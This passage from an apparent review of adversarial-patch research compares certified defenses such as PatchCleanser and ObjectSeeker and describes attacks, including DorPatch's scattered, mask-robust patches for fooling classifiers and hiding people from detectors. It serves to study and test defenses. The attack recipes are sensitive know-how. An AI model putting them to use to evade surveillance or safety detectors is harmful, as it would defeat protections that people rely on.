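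Zheng and colleagues have a better kind of explanation for why attacks on Jedi and Z-Mask fail. They argue that a patch needs high entropy or very strong activations to fool a detector, so suppressing these properties to escape the defense also weakens the patch. If they are right, even a perfect search would fail. But their evidence is an attack that failed to fool the detector and escape the defense at once, and a poor search would give the same result. An evaluator could rule out a poor search by showing that the search reaches each goal separately and then varying the weight between them, as Chou and colleagues did for SentiNet.

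Other results count against both claims. In Jing and colleagues' tests, most patches escaped Jedi without any adaptation, so an attacker may not need to lower a patch's entropy. As for Z-Mask, Tarchoun and colleagues state that realistic patches have compromised defenses based on feature analysis, which suggests that a patch can work without extreme activations.

### A natural look and knowledge of the defense

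A patch can evade a defense because it looks unlike the patches the defense was built for, or because the attacker optimised it against that defense. Most experiments so far test one of these causes at a time.

| Patch | Attacker ignores the defense | Attacker optimises against the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | LGS keeps 78% accuracy (Chiang and colleagues) | LGS keeps 14% accuracy (Chiang and colleagues) |
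| Natural-looking | SAC leaves mAP at 11.62 under DM-NAP (Lin and colleagues) | DisPatch keeps mAP above 84 under GNAP (Ma and colleagues) |

*IAP* (2025) is another case of evasion without knowledge of the defense. It optimises patches against the unprotected classifier while keeping them invisible to people, then tests them on six defenses. They succeeded in 100% of cases against SAC, while the best other attack reached 11.6%. The patches are faint changes to the image that do not depict anything, so an inconspicuous patch can defeat SAC without a generative prior.

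In theory, a natural look gives the attacker no advantage over the defense. Let $S$ be the set of all patches of a given size, $S_G$ the patches that an image generator can draw, and $J$ the attacker's loss with the defense included. Since $S_G$ is part of $S$:

$$\min_{\delta\in S}J(\delta)\ \le\ \min_{\delta\in S_G}J(\delta)$$

Natural-looking patches are a subset of unrestricted patches, so the best unrestricted patch is at least as strong as the best natural-looking one. A defense that withstood every unrestricted patch would also withstand every GNAP or DM-NAP patch. When a natural-looking patch defeats a defense that passed its developers' tests, the developers had not tested it against the strongest attack.

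In practice, an image generator may help because searches are imperfect. A search that starts from random pixels may get stuck among noisy patterns that the defense detects. If it starts from a natural-looking picture instead, the defense may not detect the patch to begin with, and the search only has to make the patch more harmful while keeping it undetected.

Little research has tested natural-looking patches designed against a specific defense. Ma and colleagues' experiment seems to be the only published one from 2025 or 2026 that combines a generative prior with knowledge of the defense, and it covers one defense and one patch method, the GAN-based GNAP from 2021. There seems to be no such test with a diffusion-generated patch like DM-NAP, or against NAPGuard, the defense built for natural-looking patches.

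## How masking guarantees a classifier's answer

A defense that withstands an adaptive attack might still fail against a better search. A certified defense rules this out for the images its proof covers. The leading method for image classifiers masks parts of the image and compares the classifier's answers.

### Bounding the effect of any patch

After breaking LGS and digital watermarking, Chiang and colleagues developed the first certified defense against patches. For each pixel, they pass a range of values through the network instead of a single value. A pixel outside the patch has a range that contains only its actual brightness. A pixel inside the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, the darkest and brightest possible. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the limits of its output follow from the upper limits $\overline z$ and lower limits $\underline z$ of its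 input:

$$W\,\frac{\overline z+\underline z}{2}+b\ \pm\ |W|\,\frac{\overline z-\underline z}{2}$$

Suppose a unit doubles one pixel's brightness and subtracts another's. If the first pixel lies inside the patch and the second has a fixed brightness of 0.4, the result lies between 2 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 and 2 × 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, whatever the attacker prints.

After the last layer, Chiang and colleagues compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class. If the correct class's score is still higher, no patch in that position can change the answer. They repeat the check for every possible position, of which there are 784 for a 5-by-5 patch on a 32-by-32 image. The proof covers a picture of a dog as well as a noisy patch, because both consist of values between 0 and 1.

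But the ranges are too wide. They include combinations of values that no single patch can produce, so the check often fails even when no patch could fool the network. Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduced accuracy. Their best network for 5-by-5 patches on the small images of CIFAR-10 classified 47.8% of clean images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 30.3%. They considered the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

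Later defenses limited how much of the network a patch can affect. PatchGuard and BagCert use networks with small receptive fields, where each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. Derandomized smoothing shows the classifier one narrow strip of the image at a time and counts the answers as votes. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explains how large the leading class's margin must be to certify the result. A patch of width $v$ touches at most $\Delta=v+b-1$ strips of width $b$, and each of those votes can move from the leading class to the runner-up, so the margin must be at least $2\Delta$ votes. With 224 strips of 19 pixels and a 32-pixel patch, $\Delta$ is 50 and the margin must be at least 100 votes. Both approaches base each feature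 or vote on a small part of the image, and the best of these defenses classified only about 55% of clean ImageNet images correctly, when undefended models reached 80% to 90%.

### A set of masks that covers every position

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) leaves the classifier as it is and changes only the image. It masks the image by setting a square of pixels to zero, then runs the classifier on the result. A mask that covers the whole patch removes the attack. Because the defender doesn't know where the patch is, PatchCleanser uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

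The defender assumes a maximum patch width $p$ and decides how many mask positions $k$ to use along each side of an image of width $n$. The distance $s$ between neighbouring masks and the mask width $m$ are then:

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, $s$ is 193 / 6 rounded up, which is 33, and $m$ is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132, and the last one starts at 160 so that it ends at the image's edge.

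| Mask covers columns | Starting columns of the patches it covers |
|---|---|
| 0–63 | 0–32 |
| 33–96 | 33–65 |
| 66–129 | 66–98 |
| 99–162 | 99–131 |
| 132–195 | 132–164 |
| 160–223 | 160–192 |

A 32-pixel patch can start at any column from 0 to 192, and the second column of the table includes all of these. If the masks were even one pixel narrower, at 63 pixels, a patch starting at column 32 would extend one pixel past the mask at column 0, and the mask at column 33 would miss the patch's first pixel.

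The same calculation applies to the rows, so 6 × 6 = 36 masks cover all 37,249 possible patch positions. The same masks also cover a patch of any shape that fits inside a 32-by-32 square. Each mask hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of a 32-by-32 patch.

### Two rounds of masking

Covering the patch with one mask isn't enough, because the defender still has to work out which of the 36 answers to trust. In the example, most patches fit under only one mask. The attacker may therefore control the other 35 answers, and a majority vote would favour the attacker. PatchCleanser decides as follows:

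1. Apply each mask separately and record the classifier's label. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it on the image and add every mask of the set in turn.
3. If the label stays the same under every added mask, return it.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a photograph of a dog, with the patch's top left corner at column 70 and row 150. Only one of PatchCleanser's 36 masks, which starts at column 66 and row 132, covers the patch. In the first round, the classifier answers "dog" with this mask, "cat" with another and "toaster" with the remaining 34. PatchCleanser then checks the two masks that disagree with the majority by adding a second mask to each. Adding the covering mask to the one that gave "cat" hides the patch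 and changes the answer to "dog", so PatchCleanser rejects "cat". The mask that gave "dog" already hides the patch, and the answer stays "dog" with every second mask, so PatchCleanser returns "dog".

### The proof

The guarantee depends on a condition that the defender checks on the clean image $x$, whose correct label is $y$. If $f$ is the classifier, $M$ the set of masks and $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the condition is:

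$$f(x\odot m_1\odot m_2)=y\quad\text{for all } m_1,m_2\in M$$

The classifier has to be right under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which is the same as a single mask. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, so the classifier runs 666 times.

Let $x'$ be the same image with a patch and $m^{*}$ a mask that covers the patch. The two images differ only in the patch's pixels, and the mask sets those pixels to zero in both:

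$$x'\odot m^{*}=x\odot m^{*}$$

The patched image and the clean image are therefore identical once $m^{*}$ is on them, and remain so if the defense adds any other mask. By the condition above, the classifier gives the correct label $y$ on every one of these images. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

- **All first-round labels agree.** One of them comes from $m^{*}$ and is correct, so all are correct.
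- **A disagreeing mask passes the second round.** One of the added masks was $m^{*}$, which gave $y$. The label was the same under every added mask, so it is $y$.
- **No disagreeing mask passes, and the defense returns the majority label.** If that label were wrong, $m^{*}$ would be one of the disagreeing masks. Every mask added to it gives $y$, so it would have passed, and the defense would have returned $y$ in the second round.

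A natural look makes no difference because the mask deletes the patch, so the patch's content does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation. The masked image is the same whether the patch showed noise, a flower or a photograph of a dog. The proof does not require the defense to find the patch, so a natural-looking patch has no detection step to evade. An attacker who knows the weights, the masks and the decision rule can still choose only what lies under $m^{*}$.

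The proof also holds for any classifier that passes the check, so a defender can use any architecture and retrain it without losing the guarantee. *PatchCleanser* therefore does not need to report adaptive attacks to support its certified accuracy.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues' best classifier, a Vision Transformer, labeled 84.8% of the ImageNet test images correctly without a defense. The table compares this classifier, protected by PatchCleanser, with a version of PatchGuard, the strongest earlier certified defense in their comparison. "Clean" is the percentage of unpatched images that the defended classifier labels correctly, and "certified" is the percentage that also pass the check.

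| Patch, share of image | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 32.3 |
| 2% (32 pixels wide) | 83.9 | 62.1 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 | 54.1 | 19.7 |
| 8% (64 pixels wide) | above 80 | 46.1 | – | – |
| 25% (112 pixels wide) | above 80 | 20.5 | – | – |

Against a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser certified more images than PatchGuard classified correctly without any attack, and it lost less than one point of clean accuracy. The loss is small because masks rarely change the answer on a clean image. When all 36 labels agree, the defense returns that label immediately.

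Certified accuracy falls faster as patches grow, because larger patches require larger masks and the classifier has to be right under every pair of masks. Doan and colleagues' flowers needed to cover about 10% of the image. At that size, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy should be between 20.5% and 46.1%, if the flower fits inside a square of about that area.

The defender has to choose the patch size before the attack. Because the check depends only on the masks, masks for 64-pixel patches give a certified accuracy of 46.1% even when the patch is smaller, whereas masks for 32-pixel patches would give 62.1% against patches up to that size. The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender planned for, while choosing too large a size lowers certified accuracy but barely affects clean accuracy.

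Yang and colleagues try to estimate the patch's size from the image by starting with large masks and shrinking them until none covers the patch. Their method assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image and that any one of its pixels can fool the classifier by itself. The second assumption is risky because it describes an unusually strong patch. If a real patch loses its effect when a mask covers most of it, the estimate may be too small, and masks based on it would leave part of the patch visible.

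Xiang and colleagues also extended the masks to other threat models, testing each on 500 ImageNet images. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, they used masks for six shapes, such as 5 by 224 and 23 by 38 pixels. Certified accuracy was 49.8% against all such rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares alone. It was 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. With two patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks, because each of the two rounds now uses a pair.

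### Training the classifier to see past the masks

The check is all-or-nothing for each image, so an image can fail because one mask hides an important detail. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified almost nothing with an ordinary classifier on the German traffic sign benchmark GTSRB. They used 36 masks, and the patches covered 2.4% of the image. Their smaller network made errors on about 3% of images with a single mask near the edge, but on 50% to 59% with a mask over the centre. The signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit images passed the check.

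To fix this, they train the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the defense's masks, with extra weight on the central positions, so the network learns to use whatever remains visible. The table shows percentages for a ResNet-50 on 2,000 test images. The last column gives accuracy under patches optimised against the classifier without its defense.

| Training | Clean accuracy with the defense | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, no defense | Accuracy under attack, with the defense |
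|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| With the defense's masks | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

The 55-point gain in certified accuracy came with a 2.4-point drop in clean accuracy. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is far too large to be due to random variation in training. The attack was weak, since it did not account for the defense and the undefended classifier was still right about three quarters of the time. The 85.7% accuracy under this attack is therefore little evidence of how the defense would perform against a determined attacker, but the 60.0% certified accuracy holds for any patch of that size.

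Xiang and colleagues had seen a similar effect on photographs of house numbers, where masks also hide digits. Their ResNet had a certified accuracy of 0.9% after ordinary training and 65.3% after training on images with random squares cut out. On ImageNet, the same training raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0%, but the Vision Transformer's only from 59.4% to 62.1%. They suggest that Vision Transformers already handle missing regions better.

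### What the guarantee costs to run

PatchCleanser runs the classifier at least 36 times per image instead of once, and up to 666 times if the predictions for many masks disagree. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor, this took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image on average, compared with 17 milliseconds for the Vision Transformer alone. To save time, the defender can run the masked images in parallel on several processors or use fewer masks. With only four masks, the time falls to 79 milliseconds, but each mask is then 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image, and certified accuracy falls from 62.2% to 44.3%.

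Xiang and colleagues also describe challenger masking, a variant that limits the number of classifier runs in the worst case. When two masks give different labels, the variant applies both at once. If the result matches the challenger's label, the current candidate is eliminated, and otherwise the challenger is. If the image passed the check, the mask that covers the patch is never eliminated, because the image is clean whenever that mask is on it and the label is then always correct. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 35 comparisons and 71 runs in total. Certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because, on images that did not pass the check, a wrong label needs to win only single comparisons.

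### CertMask and its missing proof

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, claim much higher certified accuracy with a single round of masking. Their masks overlap so that several of them, six in the main experiments, completely cover every possible patch. If the classifier gives all the masked images the same label, CertMask returns that label. If the labels disagree and one occurs exactly six times, it returns that one, on the reasoning that the six masks covering the patch must have produced it. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

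The table shows clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet with a Vision Transformer, as Lyu and colleagues report them.

| Patch, share of image | PatchCleanser | CertMask |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1 / 66.4 | 84.1 / 77.6 |
| 2% | 83.9 / 62.1 | 84.5 / 75.5 |
| 3% | 83.8 / 59.0 | 84.5 / 74.0 |

The 13-point gain at 2% would be a major advance if the guarantee were equally strong, but the published proofs do not establish that. The four theorems in *CertMask* are all about how many masks it takes to cover a patch. None shows that the vote returns the correct label, and Lyu and colleagues do not explicitly state the condition an image must meet to count as certified.

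The vote can fail in principle. Suppose six masks cover the patch and give "dog". The patch remains at least partly visible under all the others, so the attacker may influence their labels. If one of them also gives "dog" and the rest give "toaster", "dog" occurs seven times, no label occurs exactly six times, and CertMask returns "toaster". If instead six of them give "cat" and none give "dog", both labels occur exactly six times, and the rule doesn't determine which to return. An attacker may not be able to arrange the labels this precisely, but a certificate has to rule it out, which is the purpose of PatchCleanser's second round.

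Lyu and colleagues' own results for 3% patches add to the doubt, because certified accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, when each patch lay under only one mask. In that setting, the correct label may occur once among many, and the attacker can create a tie if just one other mask produces a different label, so a valid certificate should be hard to obtain. The reported figures may measure something weaker, such as how often the classifier is right under each single mask, but *CertMask* does not give enough detail to tell.

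The claimed savings are also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues point out that the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with its square. But CertMask needs many more masks. For 2% patches, it uses masks 48 pixels wide, and its formula for a 224-pixel image gives

$$\left\lceil\frac{3\times224}{48-32}\right\rceil\times\left\lceil\frac{2\times224}{48-32}\right\rceil=42\times28=1{,}176$$

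masks, and as many runs for every image. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs for most clean images and never more than 666. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

Until someone proves that CertMask's vote is safe, PatchCleanser's two rounds remain the sounder basis for a guarantee. Improvements that keep the two rounds have been smaller. The best one that Lyu and colleagues cite uses a classifier trained on images with the most harmful masks, and reaches 64.9% certified accuracy against 2% patches, with 82.4% clean accuracy. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds to classifiers that assign several labels to one image.

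### Images without a certificate

A certified accuracy of 62.1% means that, for 62.1% of test images, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser give a wrong answer. The other 37.9% have no such guarantee. PatchCleanser classifies more than half of them correctly when no patch is present, but an attacker may be able to change its answer on any of them.

Xiang and colleagues show the difference with an attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. They optimised patches against the undefended classifier and then ran PatchCleanser on the patched images.

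| Attack | Correct without a defense | Correct with PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, one patch position | 1.7% | 77.2% |
| 200 steps, ten patch positions | 0% | 69.9% |
| Any patch of this size (certified) | 0% | 63.6% |

The stronger attack lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy by more than seven points. An even stronger one, especially one that included the defense, could lower it further, but never below 63.6%. PatchCleanser's accuracy under the best possible attack is therefore between 63.6% and 69.9%.

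Without a certificate, PatchCleanser can make a classifier less accurate. In Saxena and colleagues' test with ordinary training, it lowered accuracy on patched traffic signs by two points because the classifier misread the masked signs.

Xiang and colleagues found higher certified accuracy for pictures with large objects, since one or two masks can hide a small object entirely. By class, certified accuracy ranged from 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs to 4% for screens and Appenzellers, a breed of dog. The average of 62.1% therefore overstates the protection of some classes and understates that of others, and an attacker who can choose the target would choose a screen.

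The check compares the classifier's answers with the correct label, which the defender knows for test images but not for a new photograph. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat certified accuracy as an estimate of the defense's overall performance and do not claim to guarantee the answer for any particular new image.

A defender could try to get around this by using the classifier's answer to the unmasked image in place of the correct label, and issuing a certificate if every pair of masks gives that answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that this never certifies an image that an attacker has changed successfully. If the clean image passed the check, the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the fooled classifier's answer to the unmasked image, so the defender issues no certificate. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label for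 such an image, but the defender cannot tell it apart from a clean image on which the classifier's answers also disagree.

*MRCert* addresses this with up to four masks at a time. If the classifier gives the same label for the unmasked image and under every pair of masks, MRCert treats the image as clean. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which no two further masks change the label, and infers that this mask has removed a patch. In both cases, it issues a certificate only if the label also stays the same under one more mask. The defender needs the extra masks to allow for a second patch in addition to any already there. On ImageNet, MRCert reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on inputs that already carried an adversarial patch 16 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues assume that every input is a clean image with at most one patch of the allowed size.

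## What the guarantees cover in object detection and where they end

PatchCleanser protects classifiers, but most patches that look natural are meant to hide people from object detectors. A detector returns a list of boxes, and masking part of a street scene changes that list even without an attack, because the mask covers some of the people. A defender therefore can't just check whether the detector returns the same list under every mask.

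The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues includes two certified defenses for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Their proofs hold for any patch content, whether a picture of a dog or noise. But they guarantee something weaker than a correct bounding box, and they cover only a small share of objects when the patch is on the object, as it is when a person wears a natural-looking patch.

### Raising an alarm when an object has no box

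Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, combine an ordinary detector with an image classifier that is itself certified against patches:

1. Run the ordinary detector and keep its boxes.
2. Use an adapted version of the certified classifier to estimate, for every place in the image, whether an object is there.
3. If the boxes account for all the places where the classifier finds an object, return the boxes. If a cluster of such places has no box, raise an alarm.

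A patch can remove the detector's boxes but has only limited influence on the classifier, which computes each internal feature from a small window of the image. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the windows are $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring windows start $s$ pixels apart, the number of features it can affect along each side is at most:

$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

If a detector computes each feature from a 33-pixel window, and the windows start every 8 pixels, a 32-pixel patch affects at most 8 of the 48 features along each side of a 416-pixel image.

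Certified classifiers at the time made many errors on clean images, but DetectorGuard avoids most of the resulting loss in performance by keeping the detector's box when the classifier misses an object. Xiang and Mittal report that clean performance fell by less than 1%.

For a certified object, DetectorGuard either detects at least part of the object or raises an alarm, whatever the patch shows. The guarantee does not cover the class label. Someone wearing a patch could also set off an alarm in every frame without breaking the guarantee, and because the alarm does not locate the person, a guard would have to find them by eye.

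### Masking everything on one side of a line

In *ObjectSeeker* (2022), Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues aim to recover a box for the hidden object instead of raising an alarm. Their defense needs no certified classifier:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at equal distances across the image. Mask everything on one side of a line, then everything on the other side, and repeat for each line. This gives 120 masked images.
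2. Run an ordinary detector on the original image and on all the masked ones.
3. Discard a box from a masked image if a single box from the original image covers more than 60% of it, since it is probably a duplicate.
4. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and add the results to the original boxes.

If a line does not cross the patch, one of that line's masks removes the patch completely. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker does not need to assume a patch size to choose its masks.

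The detector then has to find the object in what remains visible. Suppose a person 100 pixels wide and 250 pixels tall wears a 50-pixel patch in the middle of the chest, 60 pixels below the top of the head. A mask that covers the patch from above leaves at most the lower 140 pixels, and one from below leaves at most the head and shoulders. A mask from either side leaves a strip at most 25 pixels wide. If the detector cannot recognise a person from any of these parts, ObjectSeeker cannot certify that person.

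### Why the attacker cannot delete the recovered box

The attacker still controls the boxes in the original image and could use one to make ObjectSeeker discard a good box as a duplicate. The proof limits the damage this can do. Let $b_g$ be the true box around the object and $b_m$ a box that the detector finds when a mask covers the patch. Vertical bars stand for area, $b_m\setminus b_g$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the object, and $\tau$ is the 60% threshold. If

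$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_g|}{|b_g|}>T$$

then the output always contains a box with the correct label that covers more than a share $T$ of the object.

To make ObjectSeeker discard $b_m$, the attacker needs a box that covers more than $\tau|b_m|$ of its area. At most $|b_m\setminus b_g|$ of the covered area can lie outside the object, so the attacker's box must cover part of the object with the rest. If ObjectSeeker does not discard $b_m$, the box stays in the output, and merging can only enlarge it.

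For example, if a true box covers 20,000 pixels and a recovered box covers 8,000, of which 800 lie outside the object, the guaranteed share is (0.6 × 8,000 − 800) / 20,000, or 20%. Xiang and colleagues set $T$ to 0 in their main tests, so a recovered box of any size is good enough if more than 40% of its area lies on the object.

To certify an object, the defender needs such a box for every patch position in the threat model. This check requires the true box and a stated patch size, but running the defense requires neither.

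### Certified rates depend on where the patch is

Xiang and colleagues report certified recall, the share of labelled objects that pass the check. They distinguish patches that overlap the object's box, patches far from it (more than 10% of the image's width and height away) and patches in between. The table shows the certified recall, in percent, of the detector YOLOR against one square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are standard photo collections with 20 and 80 object classes.

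| Defense | Photographs | Far from the object | Close to it | On it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | VOC | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, label not guaranteed | VOC | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| ObjectSeeker, label guaranteed | VOC | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| DetectorGuard | COCO | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, label not guaranteed | COCO | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| ObjectSeeker, label guaranteed | COCO | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

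The confidence thresholds were set so that each defended detector finds 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects in clean images, which caps certified recall at those figures. ObjectSeeker lowered clean AP by at most 1.4 points. DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images.

People wear natural-looking patches or hold them in front of their bodies, so the last column is the relevant one. The best guarantee there covers about a fifth of the objects. Replacing YOLOR with a transformer-based detector raised this share to 26.9% on VOC but lowered it to 14.2% on COCO. These figures are averages over all classes, and the rate for people alone may differ.

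Part of the gap cannot be closed because about 47% of COCO objects are smaller than 1% of the image, and the patch can cover many of them completely.

The guarantee is also weaker than the usual standard for a correct detection. A box around the whole image covers 100% of every object in it, so it would satisfy the guarantee without locating any of them. Xiang and colleagues therefore built another version that guarantees an overlap of at least half, the threshold used in AP@0.5. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only when the patch was far from the object. Neither defense guarantees a box with that much overlap for a person who wears the patch.

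Both defenses also guarantee only that the detector does not miss an object. An attacker can still add false boxes, because ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the original image.

### A high score and a guaranteed minimum

Zheng and colleagues ran both certified defenses against T-SEA, the conspicuous patch built to transfer between detectors. The table shows AP@0.5 for people when the scene contains one or two patches.

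| Defense | One patch, YOLOv3 | One patch, Faster R-CNN | Two patches, YOLOv3 | Two patches, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 43.67 | 29.83 | 41.04 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 70.63 | 68.32 | 70.04 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 71.45 | 68.91 | 71.03 |
| LGS | 78.37 | 74.23 | 74.81 | 71.48 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.92 | 85.23 | 84.14 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 86.12 | 84.04 | 83.57 |

NutNet and NAPGuard beat the certified defenses by about 18 points on YOLOv3 with one patch. But this is a score against a particular patch, whereas a certificate concerns the worst patch an attacker could make. Let $R(\delta)$ be the share of objects that a defended detector still finds under patch $\delta$, and $S$ the set of all patches in the threat model. If the T-SEA patch belongs to $S$, then:

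$$R_{cert}\ \le\ \min_{\delta\in S}R(\delta)\ \le\ R(\delta_{\text{T-SEA}})$$

A test against T-SEA gives an upper limit on a defense's robustness, and certified recall gives a lower limit. The proven lower limit for NutNet and NAPGuard is zero. The two limits can be far apart. LGS, for example, also beat both certified defenses here, but Chiang and colleagues broke it on a classifier with an adaptive attack.

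The 69.16 for ObjectSeeker is not a guaranteed minimum either, because it comes from one attack and a better attack could lower it. It cannot be compared directly with certified recall on VOC or COCO, because the photographs, patch sizes and standards for a correct box differ.

DetectorGuard's score is harder to interpret. It returns either the ordinary detector's boxes or an alarm and never adds a box, so it could not have raised AP from 32.20 to 68.50 unless Zheng and colleagues somehow counted alarms in its favour. ObjectSeeker may lose AP because some of its recovered boxes cover only part of a person, which satisfies its guarantee but not the overlap threshold of AP@0.5.

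The comparison includes no natural-looking patch. Feng and colleagues did test ObjectSeeker on such patches, but their results also concern fixed patches.

### Larger patches and more of them

A certificate for a patch covering 1% of the image does not apply to one covering 5%. ObjectSeeker runs the same way for any patch size, but the defender has to repeat the certification for each size. When Xiang and colleagues increased the size from 1% to 10%, certified recall barely changed for patches away from the object and fell gradually for patches on it. Shape mattered less. For rectangles covering 1% of the image, with width-to-height ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, certified recall for patches on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%.

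Real patches can exceed 1% of the image. Thys and colleagues used a cardboard patch 40 cm square. On a person 1.7 metres tall, it covers more than 1% of a square image once the person fills about 43% of the image's height. Clothing covered with an adversarial texture, such as TC-EGA, is a bigger problem because a mask that removes the whole texture also removes most of the wearer, leaving little for ObjectSeeker to detect.

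To defend against several patches, the defender has to mask several regions at once. Xiang and colleagues tried this against two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images, using all pairs from a set of 40 masks. Clean AP stayed at 94.4, but certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches on it. These rates may be too high, because they checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, and an object that passed might have failed at another pair.

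Running time also rises steeply. Against one patch, ObjectSeeker already runs the detector 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues cut the time per image to 40 milliseconds on VOC with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as an undefended detector, and it certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the time allowed is less than about 20 times the undefended detector's running time.

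With 36 masks, PatchCleanser needs about 630 classifier runs to certify one image against a single patch. He, Ma and colleagues calculate in *DorPatch* (2024) that this rises to about 198,000 runs for two patches and 25.5 million for three. PatchCleanser's Vision Transformer took 17 milliseconds per run, so certifying against three patches would take about five days per image on one processor. Using fewer masks would save time, but each mask would hide more of the image. Zheng and colleagues leave support for more and larger patches to future work.

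### A scattered patch that survives masking

DorPatch, the attack that He and colleagues developed, does not keep the patch in one region. It spreads small squares across the whole image, so that no single mask can cover them all. Scattering alone is not enough, because masking a few squares may break the pattern. DorPatch therefore also makes the pattern work when part of it is missing. The attack on a photograph $X$ solves this problem:

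$$\min_{M,\Delta}\ L_{adv}+\lambda_1L_{grp}+\lambda_2L_{den}+\lambda_3L_{str}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\lVert X_\Delta-X\rVert\le\epsilon$$

$M$ marks the pixels that the patch occupies, $\Delta$ gives their colours, and $X_\Delta$ is the patched photograph. The terms have different purposes:

- $L_{adv}$ measures how far the classifier is from making the wanted error. At each step, He and colleagues compute it on 128 copies of the patched photograph with random squares hidden, an approach they call image dropout.
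- $L_{grp}$ keeps the number of patch pieces small. Each piece measures at least 7 by 7 pixels, so that an attacker can cut it out and stick it on.
- $L_{den}$ spreads the pieces evenly over the image.
- $L_{str}$ favours smooth shapes and edges and steers the pieces towards areas with a lot of detail, where people are less likely to notice them.

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the patched photograph close to the original. He and colleagues first choose where the pieces go and then optimise their colours. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, the search eventually settles on the most common one, because PatchCleanser checks whether its predictions on the masked images agree.

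The table shows results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier labels correctly. Each patch covers 12% of the image, and PatchCleanser's masks are large enough to cover a single patch of that size. The last column is the share of photographs that PatchCleanser mislabels but still certifies. LaVAN uses one noisy patch. IAP is an older attack than the 2025 method of the same name. It uses a GAN to draw one inconspicuous patch for each photograph. RP2 scatters graffiti-like stickers without preparing them for masking.

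| Attack | Correct without a defense | Correct with PatchCleanser | Wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 0.0% | 81.6% | 0.0% |
| IAP | 25.4% | 63.7% | 0.0% |
| RP2 | 0.0% | 22.2% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch | 0.8% | 1.0% | 75.8% |

When DorPatch's patches covered 3% of the image and PatchCleanser used masks sized for them, PatchCleanser still certified wrong answers for 49.8% of the attacked photographs.

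The decisive feature behind these results is the patch's robustness to masking. When He and colleagues removed image dropout from the attack with 3% patches, PatchCleanser's accuracy rose from about 10% to between 86.7% and 89.8%, and it certified no wrong answers. Removing the term that spreads the pieces evenly had a much smaller effect. An inconspicuous look does not explain the results, since PatchCleanser never certified a wrong answer under IAP.

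He and colleagues also printed two street-sign photographs, stuck the pieces of a DorPatch patch on them and filmed them under different lighting and from different angles. PatchCleanser was right in at most 2.4% of the frames, compared with 66.4% to 91.4% under IAP, depending on the mask size. The pieces looked like faint green stains around the edge of the sign. DorPatch took about 30 minutes to prepare, compared with five for IAP.

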